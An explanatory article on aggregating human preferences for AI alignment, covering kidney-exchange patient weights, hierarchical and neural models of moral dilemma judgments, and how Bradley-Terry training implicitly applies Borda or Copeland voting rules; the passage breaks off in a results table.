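In the table, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1, and an otherwise identical frequent drinker has a score of 0.103. The model therefore gives a 0.91 chance that a worker will choose the first patient. Noothigattu and colleagues warned that a chance of 0.9, which corresponds to a nine-to-one ratio of scores, would not mean that the first patient is nine times as valuable.

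The ratio measures how reliably people choose one patient over the other, and they can choose very reliably even when they see only a small difference. If all 289 workers thought the light drinker was only slightly more deserving, and none ever chose the other patient by mistake, the chance of choosing the light drinker would be 1 and the ratio would be infinite. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two types, whose scores differ by a factor of more than four.

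The distinction matters because the exchange algorithm adds up the scores of all the patients in each possible set of swaps. If it simply maximized that total, one patient with a score of 1 would outweigh four patients with 0.236 each. Nobody had asked the workers whether they would let four people go without a kidney to save one. Freedman and colleagues therefore require the algorithm to maximize the number of transplants first and use the scores only to break ties.

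Even then, the size of the scores could matter. Suppose one set of swaps saves the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring type of patient, and another saves two young light drinkers with cancer in remission. The totals are 1.003 and 0.472, so the first set is chosen. The researchers also tried evenly spaced weights of 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, which keep the order but reverse this choice. In 20 five-year simulations, each type of patient had almost the same proportion of matches under both sets of weights. The ranking of the types was therefore enough to break ties in this exchange, but this result doesn't justify trusting the scores in a system that has to weigh one patient against several.

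Using the scores at all made a large difference to some patients. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without them, but with them it matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the effect was on hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange, which would need input from doctors, patients and donors.

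### Letting the weights vary between people

With a single set of scores, the algorithm always favours the light drinker in a tie, although about one answer in ten went the other way. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reanalysed the same workers' answers without assuming that everyone shares the same weights. The weights β follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the likelihood of worker k's answers is

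Lₖ(μ, Σ) = E_β [ ∏ 1 / (1 + e^−β·(chosen − rejected)) ],

where the product covers all 28 pairs and E_β is the average over the distribution of weights. Because the product is inside the average, all of one worker's answers must come from the same β. The single-score model treats the 8,092 answers as independent, so it would give the same result if someone shuffled the workers' names. The new model would not. A few workers who consistently favour older patients push up the estimated spread of the weights, while the same number of odd answers scattered over all the workers does not.

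Each time a patient-donor pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws a new β and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Freedman measured the matched patients' positions in these rankings, from 1 (best) to 8. The median over 50 simulated runs was 3.24, compared with 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. This test favours the new algorithm, because it measures success with the same rankings the algorithm used to choose the matches. The test still shows that the exchange can reflect minority views without reducing the number of transplants.

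Freedman's model describes a population but does not estimate the weights of any particular person. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, do both for the Moral Machine. They first translate the characters into more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. This reduces 24 numbers per outcome to 18. Each respondent i has a weight vector wᵢ over these features, and the chance that the respondent makes the car swerve is the logistic function of the utility gap. The weights come from a group distribution:

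wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g).

Here w^g is the group's average weight vector. The covariance matrix Σ^g describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to vary together. For example, people who value infants highly probably also value pregnant women highly, so a person's answer about one helps predict their view of the other.

This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It estimates everything together by looking for values that make

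P(answers | w) × P(w | w^g, Σ^g) × P(w^g) × P(Σ^g)

large. The first factor favours weights that fit each person's own answers, and the second favours weights close to the group's. The last two are priors, assumptions about the group that the researchers make before seeing any data.

A small example shows how the first two factors compete. Eight dilemmas each ask whether to spare one child or one adult. The group's average weight on the child is 1, which corresponds to a 0.73 chance of sparing the child. One respondent spares the child only twice in eight dilemmas, so a model of this person alone would estimate a weight of ln(2/6), or −1.10. The hierarchical estimate depends on how much the group's members differ:

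| Standard deviation of the weight in the group | Most probable weight for this respondent | Predicted chance of sparing the child |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | −0.34 | 0.42 |

If the model estimates that people in the group differ little, it predicts that this person will side with the majority next time, even though they sided against it six times out of eight. With more answers, the person's own record would outweigh the group's. The hierarchical model is therefore between a pooled model, where the standard deviation is zero, and separate models for each person, where the group has no influence.

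### What the hierarchy adds

Kim and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 randomly chosen respondents who had each completed a session of 13 dilemmas. They trained it on a person's first eight judgements and predicted the other five. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, treated each sample as one group, and compared the model with three benchmarks:

| Model | Weights | Features | Learns from other people |
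|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set for everyone | Original characters and factors | Yes, by pooling |
| Benchmark 2 | One set for everyone | Abstract features | Yes, by pooling |
| Benchmark 3 | Separate for each person | Abstract features | No |
| Hierarchical model | Separate for each person | Abstract features | Yes, through the group distribution |

The gap between Benchmarks 1 and 2 isolates the benefit of abstract features. The gap between Benchmark 2 and the hierarchical model is meant to isolate the benefit of personal weights, but it doesn't fully do so because the hierarchical model also learns which weights go together. The gap between Benchmark 3 and the hierarchical model is meant to isolate the benefit of learning from the group. The hierarchical model gained from both personal weights and the group. As the samples grew, every model improved except Benchmark 3, which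 cannot use other people's answers.

A separate check used 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States. They took longer over the dilemmas for which the model's prediction was closest to 0.5. The model was not given the response times, so this is some evidence that its probabilities track how hard people find a choice.

The assumption of a normal distribution is more doubtful. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questioned why individual values should cluster tightly around a group norm. Sivill rebuilt the model on data from a German virtual-reality study in which 201 people steered a car towards one set of obstacles or another, and the rebuilt model predicted 82% of held-out choices. A much looser prior on the spread of the weights improved accuracy significantly.

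Participants in the German study also rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill centred each person's weights halfway between the group average and these ratings, which raised accuracy to 85.5%, although the results varied more across splits of the data. People's stated beliefs can evidently help predict their choices, at least for some people.

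Sivill then tried the method on 20 more varied dilemmas, from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose as the number of hand-designed features increased to seven, then fell. With eleven features, the fitting procedure failed to converge. A person has to work out which features such different dilemmas share, without help from the model.

### From a dilemma straight to an answer

A neural network can work without the weights or the assumed distribution. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) trained one on everyone's labels in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*. Their network takes a description of a dilemma as 24 numbers and outputs the probability of each answer.

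All the participants were simulated. The researchers created six populations of 3,000 people each and set aside 1,000 people from each for testing. In one population, the moral weights followed a normal distribution, with an average and covariances loosely based on the Danish respondents in Kim and colleagues' study. The other five populations had increasingly skewed distributions with the same average and covariances. Each simulated person faced 13 random dilemmas, eight for training and five for checking the predictions, and answered according to the logistic formula.

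The network was compared with two other models. A hierarchical Bayesian model was given the population's exact average and covariances, which no real researcher would know, but it always assumed a normal distribution. A maximum-likelihood model used only a person's own eight answers. The network, trained on 2,000 people, predicted better than the Bayesian model when the values were skewed. The Bayesian model beat the maximum-likelihood model in every population, even when its assumption of a normal distribution was wrong.

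Part of the explanation may be that the average of a skewed population can be far from its typical member. Suppose nine people give a feature a weight of 0.5 and the tenth gives it −9.5. The average is −0.5, so a model that starts everyone at the average has the wrong sign for nine of them. A network trained on the labels learns that most answers go the other way. Wiedeman and colleagues also point out that people drawn from a skewed distribution are more predictable to begin with, and the network's accuracy rose with the skew.

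The researchers also tried to personalise the network by briefly training it further on one person's eight answers. This had no significant effect, so they dropped it, and the final network gives the same prediction to everyone who faces the same dilemma. The eight answers were still of some use, since the Bayesian model used them for its personal estimates. But the network had no information about how people's values vary, and eight labels are very few for adjusting a whole network.

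The simulation tests one risk of the Bayesian approach, a wrong assumption about how values are distributed. It can't show whether networks predict real people better. Its participants all used a weighted sum of features, so the network couldn't benefit from its ability to learn thresholds and other non-linear rules. The participants also never stopped paying attention or changed their minds.

### Larger pooled models reach a ceiling

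Researchers have since trained networks on real answers. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used a network trained on Moral Machine data to help build a simpler model that people can interpret. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 104,000 parameters. They started with 5.4 million answers, set aside for testing 1.7 million whose scenarios occurred only once, and trained on the rest.

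The transformer correctly predicted 77.1% of the test answers, and a version with an extra layer and more attention heads predicted 77.5%. The model's predictions initially depended on which outcome came first in the input, so the researchers averaged the predictions for both orders. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't need this correction, because swapping the options only changes the sign of the utility gap. Adding a pregnant woman to one side raised the chance of sparing that side by 12 percentage points, and adding a criminal lowered it by 10.

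Goel and colleagues interpret predictions near the middle as the model learning moral uncertainty, though two groups certain of opposite answers would also produce them. A pooled model gives everyone the same prediction for the same pair, so if 70 people in 100 choose B, it can be right about at most 70 of them. The scores in the kidney-exchange study imply that always predicting the more popular patient would be right about 85% of the time on those 28 pairs. More data or computing power would not raise that figure unless the model's input also identified who was answering.

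Language models trained on pooled labels face the same limit. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used answers from 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and dependents. The researchers trained four open language models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. The prompts described the patients but not the person answering.

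| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 72 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58 | 77 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 |

The best language model did no better than a decision tree. Each patient was described by three numbers, so a language model's general knowledge had little to add. The trained language models also did poorly when a third answer, to flip a coin, was allowed. They chose it fairly often, but in over 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip a coin.

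Without such training, language models can judge very differently from the people they are supposed to represent. Dickerson and colleagues also compared several language models with the 289 workers in the kidney-exchange study. The models agreed with the workers on the best two and worst two types of patient, but many gave more weight to light drinking than to youth, while the workers did the opposite. In another set of dilemmas, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the language models' answers.

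A common way to score language models hides such differences because it compares a model with human averages, and a model can match those averages while predicting many individuals badly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 10,000 driving dilemmas that vary nine factors. The test measures how much each factor changes a model's choices on average, then calculates the distance between these nine numbers and the corresponding human averages. Goel and colleagues cite a 2025 test of 52 language models in which larger models were closer to people's aggregate preferences.

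### Predicting a particular person

The most accurate recent predictions of kidney choices come from models of one person at a time. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace each weight with a curve, so that

P(A over B) = σ( Σⱼ [hⱼ(Aⱼ) − hⱼ(Bⱼ)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and hⱼ converts the value of feature j into its contribution to the choice. The curve can be a straight line, as in the usual model, but it can also level off or jump at a threshold. The value of one other feature may change its shape. The researchers trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest.

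| Model of each person | Study One, 15 people (%) | Study Two, 40 people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned curves | 90 | 90 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 |

The curves predict answers only slightly better than a weighted sum, but they better describe how someone decides. One participant treated the step from no dependents to one as much more important than the step from one to two, and considered life-years only when a patient had no dependents. The curves captured both patterns and predicted 78% of that person's answers, while logistic regression missed both and predicted 76%.

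These figures are well above the pooled models' roughly 77%, as one would expect if people's preferences differ. But the studies used different people and questions, so the gap does not exactly measure the benefit of personal models.

Outside kidney allocation, the options are often pieces of text with no ready-made features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one solution. A fixed language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the difference between two texts is reduced to 15 interpretable dimensions. A Bradley-Terry model then estimates 15 weights for each person. The researchers applied this to 2,387 people from a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons. Everyone shares the representation of the texts and only the weights are personal, so each person needs to supply fairly few labels. However, the minimum was 20 labels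 per person, which is still few for estimating 15 weights.

A single large model can also make personal predictions if its input includes the person's earlier answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on over ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. The model predicts each choice from the description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far. On participants it had not seen, its average logistic loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the same language model before this training. They report that it also predicted choices well in a moral decision-making experiment, although its training data contained no experiment of that kind.

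Showing a language model a person's previous answers is not enough by itself for it to recover that person's preferences. Dickerson and colleagues put a few of a person's kidney decisions in the prompts of models that had not been trained on people's sequences of choices, and the models failed. Centaur was trained on such sequences from tens of thousands of people, which may be why it could use a participant's history.

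## Which voting rule does a single trained model follow when people disagree?

A pooled model gives everyone the same prediction, so it produces a single ranking of the options even when people disagree. Training implicitly applies a voting rule to choose that ranking. If every option has its own utility and there are enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options exactly as the Borda rule does, which can put the majority's favourite in second place.

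### A hundred people and three options

Suppose 100 people compare three options, two at a time. Sixty of them rank A above B above C, and forty rank B above C above A. Then

- A beats B by 60 to 40,
- A beats C by 60 to 40,
- B beats C by 100 to 0.

A wins both of its majority contests and is the first choice of 60 people. The Borda rule looks at average win rates instead:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
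- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

So Borda puts B first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same proportions in an example with five people and three colours. Borda picks red, although three of the five people like blue best.

We can fit a pooled Bradley-Terry model to all 300 labels. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set A's utility to 0. The best fit then gives B a utility of about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

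| Pair | Share who prefer the first option (%) | Model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 42 |
| A over C | 60 | 78 |
| B over C | 100 | 82 |

The model predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B. More labels would not help, because the model already has the exact shares. The error arises because the model must place all three options on one scale. It must put B far above C because everyone prefers B to C. If it put A above B, A would be even further above C, but 40 people prefer C to A.

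All three predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points, but each option's two errors cancel, so its average is correct. For example, the model gives A about 18 points too few against B and about 18 too many against C, so A's average is still 60%.

The two rankings fit almost equally well. The best fit has a total loss of 1.679 over the three pairs, and the best fit that keeps A at least level with B has a loss of 1.694, less than 1% higher. But later training can turn a small gap in utility into a large difference in behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for an idealised language model trained on such scores with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If A and B were equally likely at the start and β is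 10, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

### Why the fit follows the Borda rule

The proof needs only the condition for a minimum. Write p(x, y) for the share of people who prefer x to y, u for the utilities and σ for the logistic function. If d = u(x) − u(y), the loss on this pair is

−p(x, y) ln σ(d) − (1 − p(x, y)) ln σ(−d),

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p(x, y), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change in u(x) can reduce the total loss, so these slopes must add up to zero over all of x's opponents:

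Σ σ(u(x) − u(y)) = Σ p(x, y), summing over y.

Every option's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, which is why the errors in the table cancel.

It remains to show that a higher win rate means a higher utility. Count each option as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides. The left-hand side is now the same function for every option,

f(t) = Σ σ(t − u(y)), summing over all the options,

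evaluated at t = u(x). This function always increases with t. So x has a higher utility than another option exactly when x has the higher average win rate, and that is the Borda ranking.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to training on human feedback. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input. In pooled data, who answered is hidden context, and the fit combines people's preferences by Borda. Their version adds a small penalty on large utilities, because without one the best fit may not exist. The penalty adds a term to the left-hand side that also increases with u(x), so the argument still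 holds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the result gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of A's 60 supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall from 0.7 to 0.595 and A would come first.

The theorem describes an ideal case in which the model has a free utility for each option and the data include the exact share for every pair. It allows some options to appear more often than others, but the average then gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. In the example, A moves ahead of B if C makes up less than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison. Whoever chooses the comparisons can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's preferences.

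### Majority labels lead to the Copeland rule

If the developers first reduce each pair to its majority label, the three labels are A over B, A over C and B over C. Every share in the proof becomes 1 or 0, so an option's average win rate is the proportion of majority contests it wins. This proportion is its Copeland score divided by the number of opponents.

| Option | Average win rate, all labels | Average win rate, majority labels |
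|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A comes first. The people, the model and the loss function are the same as before, and only a step that looks like routine data cleaning has changed. (The penalty on large utilities is essential here, because the three labels agree perfectly with one ranking.)

Halpern and colleagues note that developers who take majority votes usually treat the discarded minority answers as noise. Little is lost if they are noise, but if they are real preferences, the developers have replaced the Borda rule with the Copeland rule. Researchers have also run experiments on a separate question, whether individual labels or majority votes produce the more accurate model.

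### Near-duplicates can change the winner

Suppose A, B and C are answers from a chatbot, and someone adds three paraphrases of B to the list. People see no real difference between the four versions of B, so they split evenly between any two of them. A beats every version by 60 to 40, and its average win rate stays at 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A, 50% against each paraphrase and 100% against C, so its average falls from 0.7 to 0.58. Adding the paraphrases therefore moves A into first place.

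Voting theorists have long known that near-duplicate options, or clones, can distort Borda results. Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem arises especially naturally with language models, which tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends largely on how the developers sampled the responses.

To avoid this, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that adding an option close enough to an existing one give the two nearly the same utility and leave all other utilities nearly unchanged. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement, and they fix it by multiplying the loss on each pair by both options' weights. An option's weight is the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other option on the list.

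In their illustration, the possible options fill a square with sides of length 1, and three options sit at corners:

| Option | Weight before | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new option takes most of its weight from its near-duplicate at (1, 1), and the other two weights barely change. In the chatbot example, if A, B and C started with equal weights, the four versions of B would share the weight that B had alone, and B would come first again.

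Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on chatbot descriptions of Paris. They used a language model to simulate three types of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method scored romance highest at first, but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the scores for all three topics stayed about the same. This shows that the problem can occur with real text, but the researchers built the data to produce it and do not claim to know how common it is.

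The repair depends on a chosen measure of the distance between two responses, and a poor measure will treat different answers as copies or miss real copies. The guarantee also assumes that people barely distinguish between near-duplicates. If B and C in the original example were similar in wording, A might have a weight of one half and B and C a quarter each. Because all 100 people prefer B to C, B would still come first, by 0.575 to 0.55 if each response is counted as tied with itself.

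### Shared weights can break unanimity

The Borda rule respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against every other option and beats y. A pooled model with a free utility for each option has the same guarantee.

But such a model can't estimate the utility of an option that nobody has compared. A model can generalise to new options if it computes utilities from features, using the same weights for every option. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear model of this kind can rank y above x even when everyone prefers x. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and most other convex losses in common use.

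This example is based on theirs. Options a, b and c have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of people give both features a weight of 1, so they rank the options a, b, c. The remaining third give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second, so their ranking is c, b, a. The weights that best fit the pooled comparisons are 0.47 and 0.

Now add a near-copy of each option. The copies of a and b are 0.01 lower on the first feature, and the copy of c, c′, is at (−0.01, 0.02).

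| | Weights | Utility of c | Utility of c′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of people | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.01 |
| One third of people | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Pooled model | about (0.46, 0.02) | 0 | about −0.004 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the model ranks c higher. To rank the two correctly, it would need a second weight more than half as large as the first. That would worsen its predictions on the pairs involving a and b, where the features differ by one or two units. The gain on c and c′ would be tiny, because their features are so similar that the prediction for this pair stays near 50% for any moderate weights.

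*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the weights to a limited budget. Disagreement between people keeps the weights small, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features influence them most. The model can contradict a unanimous comparison if that comparison is uncommon and involves only small differences in features.

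Unanimity can still fail with a richer model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial utilities of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of their weights. Two features and three voters are enough to produce a failure, but the number of options in the construction grows with the model, from four for a linear model to 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. The proof doesn't show that large models often fail on ordinary data.

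Large groups of people also rarely agree completely about anything. Halpern and colleagues defend the test as a minimum requirement that every standard voting rule meets. Hollender and Kraiczy think the test matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that developers use to judge a chatbot's responses. A violation would then mean that one response scores higher than another despite being both less helpful and more harmful.

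A linear model trained on majority labels can still contradict a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues show that such a model recovers the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But sometimes no weights can, and the model must then contradict at least one majority. That majority may be unanimous, because the labels don't distinguish a unanimous vote from a 51-to-49 one. Ge and colleagues also prove that every linear rule that uses only majority results has this flaw.

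They propose a rule that avoids it. The rule first excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the option with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could still rank first, and fills second place and each later place in the same way. Each step only requires solving small linear programs. The rule's inputs are the unanimous preferences and the majority preference between each pair of options, so it doesn't require full rankings from everyone. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear models. On both synthetic and real data, that algorithm violated unanimity and majority rankings less often than Bradley-Terry training did.

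Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data instead. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between compared options are spread evenly over all directions and all have the same length. No comparison then has more influence because its direction is common or its difference is large. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but developers could select or reweight comparisons to come closer. Even in this ideal case, the model can go against the majority ranking.

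### A label for an option can lower its utility

Shared weights also break monotonicity, which here means that a new label in favour of an option should never lower its utility. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show the failure with two features. Their example translates easily to kidney patients. A model gives a weight of 0.5 to each dependent and 0.45 to each year on the waiting list:

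| Patient | Dependents | Years waiting | Utility before | Utility after one label for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A respondent chooses A over B. Since A has fewer dependents, a training step with a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight on dependents from 0.5 to about 0.44. This shrinks B's lead over A, as it should, but it also lowers A's own utility. As a result, the respondent's choice of A moves A below C, who was not part of the comparison.

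This update is defensible because choosing A, the patient with fewer dependents, is some evidence that dependents matter less than the model had assumed, and A's utility came entirely from having a dependent. But the respondent may have had another reason for choosing A. Fageot and colleagues worry that people who see such effects will withdraw their answers or start answering tactically.

The Bradley-Terry model with free utilities is monotone, so the failure comes from generalising. Fageot and colleagues prove that some models can generalise and stay monotone. In one of them, every option belongs to a single category, as a video belongs to a channel, and its utility is the category's score plus its own score. A label favouring one video can then improve the predictions for other videos on the same channel without lowering that video's utility. In simulations, linear models with suitable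 features were more accurate than the plain Bradley-Terry model, especially when there were few labels. The guarantee depends on the features, and most features that developers use would not qualify.

### Estimating a shared truth or choosing a voting rule

On the usual view, a model trained on pooled answers estimates one shared truth and conflicting answers are errors, so many developers would not describe the training as voting. Halpern and colleagues say that methods based on this view have worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

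Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the model estimates. If some set of utilities reproduces the true share for every pair, a flexible enough model trained on unlimited data will recover those shares. Otherwise, it will learn the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true shares, measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence over the pairs that people compared. In the 100-person example, the predictions of 42%, 78% and 82% are the closest any Bradley-Terry model can get to the true shares of 60%, 60% and 100%.

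This suggests a way to test the assumption of a shared truth. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then about 69% should prefer A to C. In the example, 60% prefer A to B and everyone prefers B to C, yet only 60% prefer A to C. People who share one set of utilities and make Bradley-Terry errors would not produce these percentages, so the fitted utilities can't be estimates of a common truth in that sense.

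Passing the test would not prove that people agree, since a divided population can produce the same shares as identical people who make random errors. This happens if each person draws their errors once and keeps them permanently.

Even if there is a shared truth, a developer who wants only to estimate it has to choose an error model, and here the choice changes the winner. Under the Mallows model, the most probable true ranking is the one that agrees with the most labels. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 220 of the 300 labels and B, A, C with 200, so A comes first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B comes first.

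Ge and colleagues accept estimation for questions with a common truth. They argue that estimation does not suit questions on which people have legitimately different values, and that developers should choose an aggregation method for those questions based on its properties. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, most notably Borda, that operate even when designers mean to stay neutral.

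Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options, so a group that wants a compromise could reasonably choose it. The usual objection is that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Supporters and critics can agree that developers should know which rule their model follows.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) warns that some properties that matter in elections have no clear counterpart in preference modeling. One is the requirement that an option ranked first by a majority must win. A preference model scores every option and doesn't choose a single winner, so the requirement doesn't directly apply. This weakens the objection that the pooled model unfairly denies A the win, but the difference between scoring options and choosing a winner matters less once developers train a chatbot to produce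 the highest-scoring responses.

### Better features do not remove the disagreement

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates two sources of loss. Embedding loss arises when the features are too coarse to tell options apart, and a richer description of the options would fix it. Agreement cost arises when no single set of utilities fits the pooled preferences, however well the model can distinguish the options.

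Their example is a cycle of three options in which two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The options have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third options the same utility, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that uses both features can give all three different utilities, but fitting the shares would require each option's utility to exceed the next one's by ln 2 around the whole cycle, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair.

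Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because they reveal more cycles. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest for a description of intermediate size.

This is not a reason for developers to hide information from the model. In the example, the model makes the same predictions with one feature as with two, so the second feature only moves the loss from one category to the other. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model can give no weight to features that don't help, so adding features can't raise the lowest loss it can reach. The increase in the experiments presumably comes from limited data or imperfect training. But the agreement cost remains even with perfect features and unlimited data, as long as the model must put all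 the options on one scale. Some methods avoid the scale by choosing at random among the options in a cycle.

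## Does it matter whether training uses every label or only the majority's?

Training on every label gives a model better estimates of how people divide on a question, but often makes little difference to how well it predicts the more popular answer. It can still change how the options are ranked, because training on majority labels leads to the Copeland rule, while training on every label leads to the Borda rule.

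Suppose ten people split 6 to 4 in favour of A on one pair and 10 to 0 on another. After a majority vote, both pairs get the single label A and have the same logistic loss. Each training step changes A's utility minus B's in proportion to a target minus the predicted chance of A. After the vote, the target is 1 for both pairs. If training uses all ten labels, the target is the share of people who chose A, which is 0.6 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

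| Current gap d | Predicted chance of A | Push towards A, majority label (either split) | Push towards A, all labels, 6 to 4 | Push towards A, all labels, 10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.12 | −0.28 | +0.12 |

When training uses every label, the four dissenting labels reduce the model's confidence if it is too high. When training uses only the majority label, only a penalty on large weights or the influence of other pairs can do this.

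The builder doesn't need ten answers to every pair to get this effect. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that drawing one person's label at random gives the same loss and gradient, on average, as using the full shares. By the same reasoning, a large dataset with one answer per pair, like most of the Moral Machine data, also trains a model towards the shares. The paper also compares training on majority labels with training on shares, using 10,000 small photographs that many people had classified. Accuracy was similar, at 85.7% with majority labels and 86.9% with shares, but the average loss against the spread of people's answers was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.51 with shares.

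A vote among a few annotators is also unreliable when opinion is close. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a share estimated from m randomly chosen people as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share. If 60% of the population prefers A, a share based on five labels has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the majority of the five will favour B 32% of the time. Training on only the majority label treats this uncertain result as certain.

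### Scruples: which action is less ethical?

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) ran an early test on ethical text in *SCRUPLES*. They collected 32,766 stories from an internet forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They extracted short descriptions of actions from the stories' titles, paired them at random, and asked crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the first was worse.

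Five workers judged each of these 10,000 pairs, and five more judged each pair in the development and test sets, which the researchers kept out of training. The researchers had first screened the workers by how well they agreed with one another. This screening removes careless people, but it may also remove some with unusual views, so the data probably understate disagreement.

They then trained two small language models by current standards, BERT and RoBERTa, separately on majority labels and on all the labels. The loss in the table is the average logistic loss against the workers' answers. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693. Macro-F1 measures how well the model predicts the majority's answer, with equal weight on each possible answer.

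| Training target | BERT, loss | RoBERTa, loss | BERT, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.604 | 0.578 | 0.728 | 0.757 |
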